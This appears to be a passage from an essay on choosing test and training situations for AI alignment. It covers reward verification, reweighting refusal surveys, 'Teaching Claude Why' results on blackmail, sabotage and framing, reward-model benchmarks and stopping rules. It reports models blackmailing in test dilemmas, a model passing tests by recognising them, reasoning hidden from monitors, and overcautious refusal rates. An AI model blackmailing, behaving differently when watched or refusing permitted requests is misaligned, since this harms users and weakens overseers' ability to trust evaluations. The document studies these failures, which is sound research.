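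The tester can get the robot's answers by reading its weights, by asking for its reward in enough states to calculate them, or by asking which of two paths it prefers. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two preferences were enough to certify any rational robot. It had to prefer reaching the goal to wandering on land, and walking on land to entering the water. If the tester can only see individual actions, Brown and colleagues use heuristics that have no guarantee. The most accurate one used the set-cover idea behind HSCOT, checking the robot's actions along the paths that would best teach someone the reward function.

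Most people can't write down their reward function. For them, the method first collects preferences, estimates the reward function and then builds a test from the preferences. In a driving simulation where a program played the person, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. In a small pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72 percent. That is too low to certify anything, though it suggests the approach isn't hopeless with real people.

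Two test environments are enough to verify that the robot is aligned to within $\epsilon$ in every environment with the same states and reward function, provided the tester can build any environment on those states and see the robot's entire policy in it. Amin and Singh's procedure for learning an unknown reward function needs more environments as the number of states grows. Verification needs fewer because the tester already knows the correct reward function and only has to check whether the robot's differs from it by at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a permitted loss $\epsilon$ of 1, that is 0.05.

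This result depends mainly on the assumption of rationality, which lets a few answers determine what the robot will do everywhere. Nobody has shown that a language model follows a single fixed reward function, and a model that recognizes a test may answer differently from how it acts. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption of shared features by pointing out that a neural network can learn complicated features, and that robots can ask for help when their features don't explain what a person wants. For a language model, this work is probably useful for dropping redundant test questions, not for certification.

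### Correcting for a deliberately skewed sample

A good selection rule asks about some kinds of situation far more often than they occur, so a simple average over the answers is misleading. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would like a chatbot to refuse a request:

| Requests | Share of use | Share of questions | People want a refusal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values conflict | 5% | 50% | 60% | 0.1 |
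| all others | 95% | 50% | 2% | 1.9 |

The raw refusal rate is $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 2 = 31$ percent. To correct it, the developer weights each answer by its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the questions. The corrected rate is $0.05 \times 60 + 0.95 \times 2 = 4.9$ percent. A chatbot that refused at the raw rate would refuse more than six times as often as people want.

The skew was still a sensible choice. With 1,000 independent answers, the reweighted figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.7 from 1,000 requests picked at random. For conflict cases alone, the standard error is 2.2 points with the skewed sample and about 7 with the random one, because the random sample would contain only 50 conflict cases.

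Reweighting corrects only the mix of kinds of situations. If the developer asked no questions about medical requests, it has no answers about them to reweight. If the selection rule picked the most extreme conflict cases, the 60 percent may not hold for the rest. If people want a refusal in only 30 percent of typical conflict cases, the correct overall figure would be 3.4 percent. The developer also has to know how common each kind is. If the 60 percent does hold but conflict cases make up 10 percent of use, the correct overall figure is 7.8 percent.

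An accurate average also doesn't ensure that the chatbot refuses the right requests. If it refused 4.9 percent of all requests at random, its refusal rate would be correct, but more than 95 percent of its refusals would be unwanted. To do better, it has to learn what distinguishes the cases. If it can tell conflict cases from other requests, it can learn a separate refusal rate for each, even from the unweighted answers. Otherwise, weighting the answers during training will at least stop it from refusing far too much.

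A chatbot that never refused anything would do what people want 95.1 percent of the time but get 60 percent of the conflict cases wrong. A developer should therefore report test scores for each kind of situation as well as the weighted average.

### The training situations in *Teaching Claude Why*

Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail and similar misbehavior provides the most direct evidence on which training situations carry over. Their main test averaged results across three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They mostly used models that were initially trained before these scenarios were published, so the initial training data couldn't have included descriptions of the test.

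The two kinds of training situation, described earlier, were temptations for the AI itself and requests for advice from a user, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The full results give the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Training situations | Responses | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none added | | | 22% |
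| the AI is tempted | it doesn't give in | 30 million | 15% |
| the AI is tempted | it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| the AI is tempted | it also reasons about its values | 85 million | about 1% |
| a user asks for advice | thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. On this test alone, the last two rows look tied except on cost. In the broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on either amount of temptation data. The commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations like those in the test and almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

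Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Their tests of the individual steps support this. A Claude model wrote the users' questions, revised them, drafted answers and then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When they skipped revising the questions, misbehavior was 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

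So asking for advice wasn't enough on its own. With weaker answers it did no better than the temptations, and with good reasoning both kinds of situation worked on the original test. To get good answers for the temptations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, whereas the advice also went through the final rewrite. The rewriting, as well as the situations, may therefore have contributed to the 28-fold saving in data.

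The difference on the broader assessment probably has more to do with the situations. Every temptation transcript fits both the rule "behave well" and the narrower rule "resist temptation in scenes like this one". The two rules agree on all the training data, much as the two moral rules did at the common trolley junctions. When a user asks how to handle a copyright dispute, there is no temptation to resist, so the narrower rule doesn't apply. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

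Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories had not been written to target blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with a different model and different documents. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made the model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference on more realistic tests of chats and agents.

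Claude wrote both the situations and the answers, using a constitution as the standard for a good answer, so these experiments didn't test asking people. The results are a reason for developers to try asking people about situations that share a cause with a known failure but look quite different, and to collect their reasons. They don't show that people's ratings of advice would carry over as well as those carefully rewritten answers did. People may also want different things from an adviser and an agent. Someone might be happy for a chatbot to explain how to get around a pointless office rule, but not for an AI agent to break the rule by itself. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail people, so the test doesn't show how to learn about questions on which people disagree.

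Kutasov and colleagues also describe trying many variants of their datasets and tracking progress on the held-out test. This is sensible, but the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 20 variants all have a true misbehavior rate of 10 percent, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest measured rate will be about 4 percent on average. The separate assessment makes luck an unlikely explanation for the advantage of the advice data, but a developer who works this way should keep one more test and use it only once.

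Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic in general. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He is summarizing experience, not reporting an experiment, so we don't know how often this happens. His view is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious approach carried over badly and the successful one took a lot of searching. The fixes that Chen and colleagues tested did carry over, but those were the strongest methods for failures that public benchmarks already measured well. A developer should assume that new feedback has had a narrow effect until a test on a distant kind of situation shows otherwise.

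### Reward models and unusual preferences

People who ask for the same information may want it in different forms, and a reward model that has learned what most people like may miss this. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this with 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles and four prompts, and a different response is best for each prompt. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which calls for a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, which calls for a long, casual one. Each prompt also comes in two paraphrases.

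They tested 24 reward models. These two were about equally accurate:

| | Right about a pair | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion), asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

No model did better than 70.0 percent on pairs or 49.3 percent on picking the best of four. Only the last column shows that Qwen3's ranking usually changed when the request was reworded, even though the meaning stayed the same. A developer who tests a reward model with a single phrasing of each situation can't detect this, so held-out situations should come in several phrasings.

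Language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and responses, and the "right" response is the one that a model had in mind when it wrote the prompt. Other models checked the items, and people inspected a fifth of them, but real users might not always agree about which response fits. Zhou and Li also did not train any policies with the reward models, and they cite earlier evidence that a better benchmark score may not lead to a better-behaved system. Still, their results show that reward models with good reputations can be unreliable when the user wants something specific, which is a reason to include unusual requests in the candidate pool.

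### Do measured values predict behavior elsewhere?

If a system had stable values, a developer could measure them in a few situations and predict its behavior in the rest. In exploratory work posted on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim tried this with requests that Zhang and colleagues had generated to bring values into conflict. A statistical model ranked each language model's values by which ones tended to win, as chess ratings rank players.

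The rankings predicted held-out comparisons of the same type, but accuracy varied by model. It was 88.1 percent for Grok-4, 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was the easiest of the three tests because the items were held out at random.

For a harder test, Tim took four of the more predictable models and used Petri to hold longer conversations with them about 20 pairs of values. The rankings still predicted the winning value more often than chance. They were less accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its preferences between the values in its pairs were weaker. For example, its ranking implied that "dramatic craft" would beat "narrative restraint" about 85 percent of the time, whereas Grok-4's implied more than 99 percent. The rankings were worse at predicting how two models would differ, and this worked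 for only some pairs of models.

The third test was about refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, on the theory that it would then refuse less, but in general it didn't. The one exception, Grok-4 on a set of requests that Claude had written, may well have been chance. Tim thinks this is because training has given these models something like fixed rules about refusing, which override their other values.

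The last two tests were small, with 20 value pairs and 10 original handwritten requests. Still, the predictions got worse as the tests moved away from the original questions, and a developer who had stopped at the first test would have been much too confident about some models. The rankings also assume that preferences don't depend on context, which a developer would want to check. If refusals matter, testing them directly is safer than inferring them from how the system weighs values in ordinary conversation.

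### When to stop asking and when to widen the pool

Kleine Buening and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues both use stopping rules that rely on the system's own beliefs. A delivery robot whose beliefs don't include sleepers will calculate that it has nothing left to learn, so the decision to stop also needs evidence from outside the system.

The simplest evidence is a learning curve. In the driving simulation, Brown and colleagues found that their tests kept getting more accurate as the simulated person answered more questions, but that the gains were minimal after about 50. That number applies to one simple task, though the same method works elsewhere. After each batch of answers, the developer retrains the system and measures it on new situations of familiar kinds and on kinds left out of training:

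| Familiar kinds | Held-out kinds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| improving | improving | keep asking |
| no longer improving | no longer improving, few serious errors | stop |
| no longer improving | still many errors | widen the pool |
| improving | no change, or getting worse | look for a narrow fix, then change the situations or the responses |

One flat result may be noise, so it is better to wait for two or three in a row. The developer should also decide beforehand which errors are serious and how many are acceptable. If 300 randomly chosen situations of one kind produce no serious errors, the true rate for that kind is probably below 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 situations without a serious error. For disasters that might happen once in a million uses, the developer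 can't afford enough human judgments and has to rely on other safeguards.

A perfect score can also be a sign that the model recognized the test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it had realized when it was being tested. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about a test is becoming a less reliable way to catch this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

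If several reward models make the same prediction about a new situation and people's answers contradict it, the models probably lack a feature that matters to people, and more questions of the same kind won't supply it. If the system does well with the original participants but badly with new ones, the developer needs to recruit more people before adding more situations. If people keep giving both answers to the same question, the question may be contested, and further answers will only measure the split more precisely.

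The developer can widen the pool of situations by adding a dimension that the errors share, or by asking participants to write situations that the pool lacks. Users will also keep making new kinds of requests after release. The developer can set aside part of the budget to have people judge the logged situations least like those already judged, and start asking people again more broadly when the system gets many of these wrong.
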